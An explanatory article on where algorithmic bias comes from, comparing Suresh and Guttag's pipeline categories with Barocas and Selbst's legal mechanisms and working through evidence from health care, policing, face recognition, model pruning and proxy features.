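# Sources of algorithmic bias: data, labels, proxies and deployment

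## What algorithmic bias is, and two accounts of its sources

Algorithmic bias is a pattern in which a computer system, usually a statistical model trained on records of past cases, treats one group of people worse than another. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to predict who will repay a loan, fall ill, do well in a job or commit another offence. Nobody has to intend the bias. It can come from the records, the choice of what to predict, the training of the model, or the way people act on its output.

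*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses two invented cases to show why it matters where bias enters a system. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. In the second, a colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on résumés and the ratings people gave the candidates. The model picks out far fewer women than men as suitable. He copies her remedy and adds many more women to the data, but the results do not change.

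These two cases illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. A *feature* is a recorded fact that the model takes as input, such as a blood test result or a line on a résumé. The *target variable* is the outcome that the model's builders want it to predict, and a *label* is the recorded value of that outcome for one past case, for example that a patient had a heart attack or that a candidate was rated four out of five. The employer wants to know whether someone would make a good technician, but no file records that. A quality of this kind is a *construct*, and the rating is only a *stand-in measure* for it. Suresh and Guttag call the stand-in a "proxy", which can be confusing because in discussions of discrimination a *proxy* is usually a feature that carries information about a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. The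 *use population* is everyone to whom an organisation applies the finished model, and it may differ from the people in the training records.

Both stories start from a *disparity*, a measured difference between groups in a model's errors, scores or resulting decisions. The researcher saw a difference in false negatives (real heart attacks that the model missed), and her colleague saw a difference in recommendations. Another common measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Several different faults can produce the same disparity, and some faults produce no disparity on the usual tests. Suppose the hiring model has an AUC of 0.9 for both women and men. The AUC measures how well the model predicts the ratings, so if the raters marked women down, a model that also marks them down will score well.

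Statisticians mean something narrower by "bias": a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, regardless of who gains or loses by it. Either kind of bias can occur without the other. A model that overestimates everyone's risk by the same amount has statistical bias but may show no disparity. Suresh and Guttag (2019) pointed out in the first version of *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a model trained on a sample that matches the population exactly can still serve a small group badly. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of the sample, so the model has less data on that group than on larger ones.

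### Five mechanisms, seen from employment law

The older of the two accounts grew out of American discrimination law. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014; final version in the *California Law Review*, 2016) went through the steps of building a model and looked for points where it could disadvantage a legally protected group. They described four mechanisms that don't require bad intent and a fifth that does.

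Defining the target variable comes first. An employer who wants a model to find "good" employees has to turn "good" into something measurable, such as high sales, fast production or long tenure. All of these measures are reasonable, but they can affect groups differently. If members of one group tend to leave jobs sooner for reasons unrelated to skill, choosing tenure puts them at a disadvantage before the model is trained.

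Training data can go wrong in its labels or in its collection. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black ones, and whose model learns from those decisions to do the same. James Grimmelmann's review of the article in Jotwell recalls a real case, in which St George's Hospital in London had a program that matched its admissions staff's judgments of medical school applicants 90% to 95% of the time and reproduced their racism and sexism. The testimony illustrates the collection problem with a firm that has few older workers. If the older workers who excel have different credentials from the younger workers who excel, a model will mostly learn to value the credentials of the younger majority.

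In feature selection, an employer decides how much detail to gather about candidates. The name of a famous university on a résumé is free information, but it may reveal little about skill, and members of some protected groups graduate from such universities at lower rates. Judging members of these groups as accurately as other candidates would require more detailed information, which an employer may decide not to pay for.

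A model that uses a proxy can predict accurately and still do harm. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It dropped the feature because residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies kept it.

The fifth mechanism is masking, in which an employer uses one of the other four to hide intentional discrimination. For instance, the employer might search for an innocent-looking feature that correlates with race and then use it to decide whom to hire. Barocas and Selbst worried less about masking than about the other mechanisms because they thought intentional discrimination was already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such complex and costly methods. Their point about cost gets weaker as the tools get cheaper.

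### Seven faults along a pipeline

Suresh and Guttag classify the same sources of bias by the step of a machine learning project at which the fault occurs. They listed six categories in 2019 and added a seventh, learning bias, in 2021. They formally model the project as a chain of functions, and the categories are easiest to define in the order of that chain.

*Historical bias* occurs when an unjust world has shaped people's true characteristics and outcomes, so that even perfect records of the whole target population will carry the injustice into the model. In 2018, women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returns 5% women is accurate, but whether it is also a fault depends on what one thinks the search ought to do, which no measurement can settle.

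The builders draw a sample from this population using a sampling function *s*. *Representation bias* occurs when *s*, or the definition of the population, leaves the model with too little information about some of the people it will be used on. For example, data from Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis, or people in Boston thirty years later.

The next step is recording, in which a function *r* turns true characteristics into features and a function *t* turns true outcomes into labels. *Measurement bias* occurs when the features or labels represent the construct poorly, particularly when they do so differently for different groups. For example, supervisors who watch one factory more closely than another will record more mistakes there, even if the workers are equally careful. With enough data, random error in a numerical label averages out, but random error in a feature generally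 weakens the relation that the model learns, however many records it has. The claim Suresh and Guttag added in 2019, that purely random noise does no lasting harm if there is enough data, is therefore too strong.

Two categories of bias arise in training, which produces the learned function *f* from features to labels. *Aggregation bias* arises when one *f* has to serve groups in which the same features go with different outcomes. For example, HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model for predicting complications may not be the best one for any group, even if the data has equal numbers from each. *Learning bias* arises when a choice made in training, such as which quantity to minimise or how small to make the model, increases differences in performance.

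An evaluation function *k* then scores *f* on test data. If the test data do not resemble the population the model will be used on, or the score obscures differences between subgroups, the result is *evaluation bias*. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a system could do badly on them with little effect on its score. The last function, *h*, turns the model's output for a new person, along with whatever else is known, into a decision. Usually *h* is a person or an institution. *Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem the model was built for and its actual use, as when a court uses a reoffending risk score to help set the length of a sentence.

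| Suresh and Guttag's category | Where the fault lies | Nearest mechanism in Barocas and Selbst |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | X and Y, before any sampling | Partly proxies |
| Representation bias | Population definition or *s* | Training data: collection |
| Measurement bias | *r* and *t* | Target variable; labelling; feature selection |
| Aggregation bias | Form of *f* | None of its own |
| Learning bias | Training of *f* | None |
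| Evaluation bias | *k* and the test data | None |
| Deployment bias | *h* | None |
| No category | | Masking; most of what proxies cover |

The bottom row matters most. Commuting distance can be measured well, drawn from a fair sample and used in a model that predicts resignations correctly, and still sort applicants partly by race. This can be classed as historical bias, since segregation shaped where people live, but that label doesn't help an engineer identify which feature to examine. Masking is missing because the scheme classifies faults by step, regardless of motive, and a dishonest employer could tamper with any step. Even the matches in the middle rows are loose. The firm with few older workers has too few records of them, which is representation bias, and credentials also relate differently to success in that group, which is aggregation bias.

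Both accounts assume that someone fitted a model to labels for one chosen outcome, but hiring tools built on large language models are not built this way. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* notes that the training of these models is very different and still poorly understood, and that there is no guarantee their recommendations track valid estimates of productivity. Large disparities are still possible, and it may be hard to identify the target variable.

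### Why a remedy has to fit its source

A typical remedy changes only one function in the chain, so a fault in another survives. Adding women to the hiring data changes *s*, but the new records still pass through the same *t*, the judgment of the raters. If the raters take half a point off every woman's score, the model can estimate that deduction roughly with a hundred women in the data and precisely with ten thousand. Conversely, new labels or a new training objective will not supply the heart-attack records that the medical researcher lacked.

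However, Suresh and Guttag observe that any repair of *s*, including hers, assumes that *r* and *t* are acceptable. They also report gender disparities in the diagnosis of conditions that involve pain. If doctors at her hospital failed to recognise some women's heart attacks, the records list those women as healthy, and more records from the same hospital would repeat the mistake. Her false negative rate could still fall, because she computes it against the same labels. The two cases are a thought experiment (in the 2019 version the first concerned a smile detector), and the result is neat because Suresh and Guttag stipulate which labels are sound.

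Suresh and Guttag also qualify the argument themselves, saying that the categories can overlap, so one project may need several remedies. In 2019 they said that more data would probably not fix historical or measurement bias, but by 2021 they allowed that deliberate over-sampling or under-sampling might counter historical bias by giving the model a sample that differs from the world. They add that a more balanced sample could also help against learning bias, so a change at one step can sometimes make up for a fault at another.

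Over-sampling can correct such a fault only as far as the designer understands it, because the designer has to decide what the data should have looked like. The employer in the second case could, in principle, over-sample highly rated women until the model recommended women and men equally often. But the employer cannot tell from the ratings how much the raters marked women down, and if they marked some women down more than others, the order among the women would still be wrong. A strict rule of one remedy per source is therefore too strong, but collecting more of the same data without a diagnosis does not fix any fault outside the sampling step. Suresh and Guttag give no checklist of remedies because they do not want to imply that a complete set exists.

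### Whether "the data is biased" explains enough

In June 2020, AI researchers argued publicly about these distinctions. Users of PULSE, a program that generates a sharp face from a blurred one, had found that it tended to produce white faces, even from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that if it were trained on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied that one cannot "just reduce harms to dataset bias". The Gradient collected the exchange.

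The two disagreed less than their tone suggested. LeCun said the next day that he had not meant data alone, and listed five causes: data, features, the model's architecture, its objective function and its deployment. According to VentureBeat, he maintained that the bias in PULSE came from the data. He still considered data the primary source more generally, arguing that modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs and that the choice between one general type of network and another will not by itself favour certain kinds of people.

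Some of the replies made arguments that were weaker than their conclusions. El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that a model trained on the entire American population to minimise squared error would make almost everyone look white, while one that minimised absolute error might make more people look black. The first objective pulls predictions towards the mean and the second towards the median. With a white majority, the median should lie closer to the majority, so the example seems to have the two effects reversed. Still, the objective does affect how a model resolves an ambiguous image. Suresh and Guttag, who cite LeCun's remark in their 2021 paper, object that it treats data as fixed and separate from the choices that produced it, though they do not call it false.

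Model compression is the best test of whether training choices matter in their own right, because the data stay the same. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. They then pruned some of the networks, deleting most of the learned weights, as is done to make models run on small devices. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but it raised false positives by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women.

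Those are relative increases from very different starting points. In absolute terms, the men's rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% and the women's from 4.12% to about 4.4%, so the women's rate was still three times as high and the gap between the sexes narrowed a little. The figures for age support the paper's claim better. The false positive rate for people not labelled young rose from 3.18% to about 4.3%, while the rate for the young barely changed from 2.59%, so the gap nearly tripled. Much of the error still came from scarce data. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, against 14% for blond women, and the networks missed 63% of blond men even before pruning. These results give some support to LeCun's point about proportions, but they are also evidence against treating the rest of the design as neutral.

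In later work, *Prune Responsibly* (2020) also found that pruning hurts under-represented and complex classes more than others, after controlling for the model, the dataset and the pruning method. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reported a non-trivial rise in group bias for specific protected attributes when pruning removed 95% to 99.5% of the weights, so moderate compression may be fairly harmless. Suresh and Guttag explain that a network with limited capacity keeps what it has learned about the most frequent features. They cite a similar result for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record but also reduces the influence of under-represented records.

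Sara Hooker (2021) argued in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* that changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her case, repairing the data requires someone to know in advance which attributes matter and to have complete labels for them, and in practice people rarely have either. The compression experiments suggested a way to audit a model without that knowledge or those labels. Hooker and colleagues compared the predictions of pruned and unpruned networks and picked out the photographs on which the two disagreed. Rare attributes turned up disproportionately often in these photographs, so an auditor could start with them.

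## Bias from the data and from the labels

Suresh and Guttag's categories include representation, measurement, aggregation and historical bias. One way to tell these four apart is to see how a gap in a model's results changes when somebody adds records, replaces the labels or fits a separate model for each group.

### Too few cases from a group

Researchers can test for representation bias by collecting more records from the group with the high error rate, using the same method, and retraining the model. If the group's error rate falls towards everyone else's, the shortage of records was at least part of the cause.

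Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, explain when extra records will not help. For each group, a model's expected squared error splits into three parts:

expected squared error = squared estimator bias + variance + irreducible error

A model's prediction error has three parts. Estimator bias is the distance between the model's average prediction, taken over many possible training sets, and the best possible prediction. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Irreducible error remains even for a perfect model, because the features do not fully determine the outcome. Having too few records can increase bias and variance, but not irreducible error. In one experiment, classifiers trained only on women's chest X-rays still did worse on women than on men for some conditions, such as a collapsed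 lung. This may be because breast tissue obscures part of the image, in which case the hospital needs better images of women, not just more of them.

A group can also be underrepresented in the data without being harmed. If the same rule works best for both groups, the model can learn it from the majority's records. Underrepresentation does harm when the minority differs in ways that call for a different rule. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, came from the United States and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it was markedly worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan.

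The best-known evidence on scarcity concerns faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classified a face as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale. These were the shares of each group that the programs got wrong in spring 2017:

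| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" classifications that were wrong. But its figures are consistent with each other only if they show the share of each group that was misclassified. Poor photographs don't explain the pattern. On the South African pictures alone, which had consistent lighting and pose, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one in the other groups.

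The companies disclosed nothing about their training data, so a shortage of darker women in it is an inference. The evidence on testing is more direct. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of Adience, a benchmark for classifying gender, and 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government face benchmark. Applying Microsoft's error rates to IJB-A's mix of people, 59.4% of whom were lighter men, gives an overall error of about 2.2%, compared with 6.3% on the balanced set. Removing every error on darker women would have lowered that 2.2% by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer competing on such a benchmark had little reason to look for the fault. Detecting this evaluation bias requires rescoring the same model on a test set with enough people from each group.

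Face analysis has improved since then, though unevenly. The US standards agency NIST reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. In May 2026 Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic disparities were shrinking in the newest programs for estimating age from a face. But organisations keep using old software. In winter 2023 the British government commissioned a test of the program all police forces use to search their national database, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the results at a lower accuracy setting. The false-positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not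 in the database that still return a match, was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. In the United States, mistaken face matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests as of March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

Adding more faces to the training set will not fix all of this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that false negatives, failures to match two photographs of the same person, depend strongly on image quality. Poor exposure is a measurement fault, and Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin.

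### Labels that are wrong for one group

Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups commit one offence a year, and the police detect 60% of the offences in the first group and 30% in the second. For every 1,000 people in each group, police files will list 60 of the 100 offenders in the first group and 30 of the 100 in the second. A model trained on these files will estimate the risk at 6% and 3% and rate the first group as twice as dangerous. Using a million records instead of a thousand would only reduce the statistical uncertainty in these wrong estimates. The model will also pass the usual tests, because the labels in the test data come from the same police.

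Researchers can detect measurement bias by comparing the data with a second measure that doesn't depend on the same people or institutions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites two such comparisons. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another team estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding.

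Suresh and Guttag's main example of measurement bias is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses arrests as a measure of crime, although the police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely. Suresh and Guttag cite the tool's higher false positive rate for Black defendants, but this is weaker evidence of mismeasurement than it looks, because the rate also depends on arrests. A false positive here is someone the tool rated high-risk who was not rearrested. If one group has a higher rearrest rate, more of its members will tend to score above any cut-off, including some who are never rearrested, even if arrests track offences perfectly.

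In health care, researchers did have a second measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year. The program used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically.

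The team compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But its scores were a much worse guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. This gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The team attributes the lower spending to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

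Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that nobody could have known in advance, so a better label alone would not raise the share as much. When the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label, the Black share of the top 3% was 14.1% for total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. The conditions model was modestly worse at finding high-cost patients; the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the total-cost model.

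The manufacturer repeated the analysis on a far larger dataset of 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same sample, features and training method but changed the label to an index of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new label is probably flawed too, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people with poor access to care go undiagnosed.

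Later work has looked for ways to catch a bad label sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could choose among the same three labels using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, provided the sample was balanced by race. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true if the check compares cost with use, but Obermeyer and colleagues essentially compared cost with illness, separately for each race, and cost failed that check.

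When no better label exists, removing features can improve a model, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show, despite the common advice to include everything available. Take two people with three arrests each, and use the detection rates above. Three arrests correspond to about five offences where the police detect 60% of them, and to about ten where they detect 30%. The person from the heavily policed area has probably offended less, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood will therefore rank the two correctly by risk of arrest but in the wrong order by risk of offending, while a model without it will give them the same score.

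Their theorem makes this exact. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *X* the features already in the model, *Z* an extra feature and *Ŷ* the best prediction of the recorded label from *X* and *Z*. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

E[Var(*Ŷ* | *X*)] − 2E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

The first term is how far *Z* moves the predictions for people who are alike on *X*, and it is never negative. The second depends on whether those movements are towards the truth. If *Z* pushes predictions the wrong way, the covariance is negative and the error rises. The error also rises if the covariance is positive but less than half the first term. If the recorded label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and extra features help.

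They tried this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county, where leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about offending and hurt under others. Nobody knows the true offending rates, so they had to simulate them and could not determine which assumption is right. Their health example is stronger because it includes a measure of need. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, they trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with the 128 that remained after removing past spending and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients.

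### One rule for groups that need different ones

Aggregation bias can occur even when the records are plentiful and correct. Suppose a positive test result means a 20% risk of disease in group A and a 10% risk in group B, and the result is equally common in both. A single model without group as an input will assign the average risk to everyone who tests positive. If A supplies nine-tenths of the data, that average is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%, which is nearly right for A but almost double the true risk for B. If each group supplies half the data, the average is 15%, which is five points off for everyone. Balancing the data therefore reduces the error for B but increases it for A, and if A still makes up nine-tenths of the patients, the average error grows.

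One way to tell this problem from a shortage of records is to enlarge both groups tenfold while keeping their proportions the same. A gap caused by too few records will shrink, but the 19% estimate will not change. Fitting a separate model for each group, or letting one model use group membership, will change the estimates to 20% and 10%. If the labels are wrong, however, separate models will reproduce each group's label errors.

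The remedy can conflict with a ban on using the protected attribute. Suresh and Guttag think predictions that ignore group membership may make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where sex and race can affect how a patient's symptoms should be interpreted. A model may also infer group membership without being given it. Petersen and colleagues note that a flexible network can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray and apply a different rule to each sex, although in practice training often fails to find the best rule for the smaller group.

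In other cases the missing information is local knowledge. Researchers studying Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret the posts. Some emojis and hashtags had local meanings, and lines that seemed aggressive could be a local rapper's lyrics. A general language tool would have misinterpreted them no matter how many ordinary tweets it was trained on.

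### Accurate records of an unjust world

Nobody can sample and measure perfectly to see whether a gap remains, so in practice one identifies historical bias by elimination.

Loan default is a hard case because groups can differ in how often they actually default. Suppose banks shut one group out of home ownership for decades. Its members now earn as much as other applicants but have inherited less, so they are more likely to default if they lose a job. As a result, 8% of them default, compared with 4% of other applicants. Collecting more records would only confirm the difference. The label is sound, since the lender wants to predict missed payments. Training a separate model for each group would still give average predicted default rates of 8% and 4%. Adding savings as a feature would better distinguish between individuals, but the group would still receive fewer loans.

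Whether to call this bias is a moral judgment, and people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about it. Suresh and Guttag do call it bias, and describe historical bias as "a normative concern with the state of the world". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites an international standard that defines data bias by whether systems perform better or worse for different groups. The loan model could perform equally well for both groups and so have no bias in that sense. Supporters of this narrower definition can argue that the lender has made no mistake, that lending regardless of risk leaves some borrowers with debts they cannot repay, and that a wealth gap should be remedied by addressing wealth directly. Opponents can reply that applicants are suffering for a wrong done to their grandparents, and that each refusal keeps the group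 from acquiring the assets whose absence causes the defaults. Google could change its image results for "CEO" to show more women at little cost, but a lender who departs from an accurate forecast has to decide who bears the losses.

Officials also use "historical bias" more loosely. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office called the fault in the British police program "historical bias in the algorithm". That fault produced false matches, which are not accurate records, so it belongs under one of the other headings.

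### Damaging clean data on purpose

Ceccon and colleagues compared some of these sources directly. They took five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, and damaged only the training and tuning data. In some runs they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records. In others they changed the same shares of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They repeated each setting ten times and tested the models on undamaged data. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often the model recognised a favourable case in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group.

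| Dataset and attribute | Undamaged | 80% deleted | All deleted | 20% relabelled | All relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Crime rates, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS (rearrest), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

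Deleting four-fifths of a group had little effect in any of the eight comparisons, which include the Adult dataset twice, once for sex and once for marital status. Deleting the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two comparisons, while relabelling a fifth of the favourable cases widened it significantly in four. The effect was small for COMPAS and Folktables, where the other features carry relatively little information about race and so are weak proxies for it.

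They also conclude that with mildly biased labels it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the standard deviation across runs was larger than the improvement.

The broader result is more convincing, within limits. Deleting a fifth of the records and relabelling a fifth of the favourable cases are not equivalent amounts of damage. Relabelling lowers a group's predictions, which directly affects the true positive rate, although the same pattern was reported for a measure that counts both kinds of error. The labels to change were chosen at random, while real mislabelling follows things like neighbourhood and access to doctors. The "undamaged" test set was only a random sample of the original data, so the COMPAS labels are still rearrests. None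 of the datasets involves recognising faces or speech, where groups can differ in the patterns a model has to learn. In these tabular datasets, a rule learned from one group seems mostly to have worked for the other, and Petersen and colleagues expect scarcity to do little harm under that condition.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When carefully collected records from a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend prioritizing their use for testing over training. Buolamwini and Gebru found errors that the companies' published documentation did not mention, using only 1,270 photographs and no access to training data.

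## Proxies: how a model can sort by an attribute it was never given

Wrong labels do one group particular harm only if the model's inputs reveal, at least roughly, who belongs to that group. Deleting the "race" or "sex" column seldom hides membership, because other columns usually carry much of the same information. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called this *redundant encoding*, and had in mind a company that replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that picks out practically the same people. Their main example was an advertising network that used browsing history, location and shopping habits to sort website visitors into 66 market segments. Capital One then used a visitor's segment to decide which credit card to show. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit, which can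 happen without any record of a visitor's race. Barocas and Selbst later applied the term to models that learn such a substitute test from data without anybody choosing it.

A proxy of this kind differs from a stand-in measure, but one column can be both. Arrests carry information about race when a model takes them as input, and they stand in for crime when a model predicts them. The two problems have different remedies. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias in a hospital program by changing the label it predicted. Deleting race from the inputs would have had no effect because race was never among them.

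### How weak clues add up

Suppose two groups are the same size, and each of several yes-or-no features is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose also that the features are independent within each group. One feature alone is poor evidence of group membership, because a "yes" means only a 60% chance of belonging to A. But by Bayes' rule, every "yes" multiplies the odds of belonging to A by 1.5, and every "no" divides them by 1.5.

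With ten features, a typical member of A has six yeses and four noes. Four of the yeses cancel the noes, which leaves odds of 1.5² = 2.25 to 1 that the person belongs to A, or a probability of about 69%. With a hundred features, the typical member has sixty yeses and forty noes, which gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and a probability above 99.9%. Guessing each person's group from the majority of their answers would be right about 73% of the time with ten features and 98% with a hundred.

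Assuming that features are independent overstates how much they reveal together, because real features such as postcode, income and school overlap. On the other hand, many real features are much stronger clues than 60 to 40. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, point out that a model without access to the most intuitive proxies uses less intuitive ones, which a reviewer is less likely to notice.

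### Encoding, use and harm

Even if the features reveal an attribute, a model may not use it, and using it may not hurt anyone. A chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex, but that may not help a model find broken collarbones. A model that sets drug doses may well use sex, and women may get better doses as a result.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves that whenever a proxy exists, changing a protected attribute and seeing whether the decision changes is an unreliable way to check whether a model uses that attribute. Suppose all the members of group A in a town live in the north and everyone else lives in the south. One lender's model approves only members of A, and another's approves only northerners. The two models make the same decision about every resident, but changing an applicant's group without changing their address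 affects only the first model's decision.

Sonna and Grastien propose finding a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, then checking whether those facts fit members of only one group. They tested this on a German credit dataset, using a male applicant whom the model rated a good risk. The facts that guaranteed his rating included being single and wanting the loan for a car. No single woman in the data had applied for a car loan, so the explanation fitted only men, and they concluded that he owed the rating primarily to his gender. The usual check, which changes only the recorded sex, would have missed this because his rating would have stayed the same. But single women do buy cars, so the finding may reflect a gap in the data more than bias in favour of men.

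### When proxies meet biased labels

Suppose 50% of the people in each of two equal groups are qualified for a job. Raters judge group A correctly but record only 30% of group B as qualified. A model with no information about group membership, and no other useful features, will predict 40% for everyone. That is too low, but it ranks everyone equally. A model with a perfect proxy will predict 50% for A and 30% for B, which fully reproduces the raters' prejudice. Partial proxies produce predictions between these extremes. With ten of the weak clues described above, the model will predict about 44% for a typical member of A and 36% for a typical member of B. With a hundred, it will predict almost exactly 50% and 30%.

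The model with the proxy will score better on an ordinary accuracy test. Its mean squared error on the recorded labels is 0.23, compared with 0.24 for the model without group information. But it is worse at predicting people's true qualifications, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.26. This is a case of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem, since the extra information changes the predictions without bringing them closer to the truth. The result also fits Ceccon and colleagues' experiment, in which false labels did the least damage where the other features were weak proxies.

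Hiding group membership can do damage too. Keep qualifications at 50% in both groups, but let B make up only a fifth of the applicants. This time the labels are right and an entrance test is unfair. No unqualified person passes it, but 80% of qualified people in A pass and only 50% of those in B. Among the people who fail, then, 17% of A and 33% of B are qualified. A model that has only the test result will give all of them 21%, and its average prediction will be 52% for A and 40% for B. If the model also has group membership, both averages return to 50%. (This is a form of aggregation bias.)

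In both examples, group information improves accuracy on the recorded labels, so an engineer cannot use accuracy to decide whether to allow it. The engineer has to know whether the labels or the features are at fault. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, therefore argues that a simple ban on using race or sex can be useless or counterproductive. She wants developers to at least keep such data when they have it, because a model is hard to check for bias without it.

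Dwork and colleagues would go further and use group information openly. Under their scheme, a regulator or a civil rights organisation might define a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people for the task. The model's probabilities of each outcome for *x* and *y* could then differ, in total, by no more than *d*(*x*, *y*). They admit that supplying this distance is one of the most challenging parts of the proposal. In the entrance-test example, the regulator would have to know how unfair the test is.

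### Testing for proxies

The most direct test for encoding is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the features together. On the hundred weak clues, that model would be right about 98% of the time. However, the result does not identify a feature to remove or show that the original model uses the information. An average score can also hide a small set of people whose group can be determined with certainty from the features.

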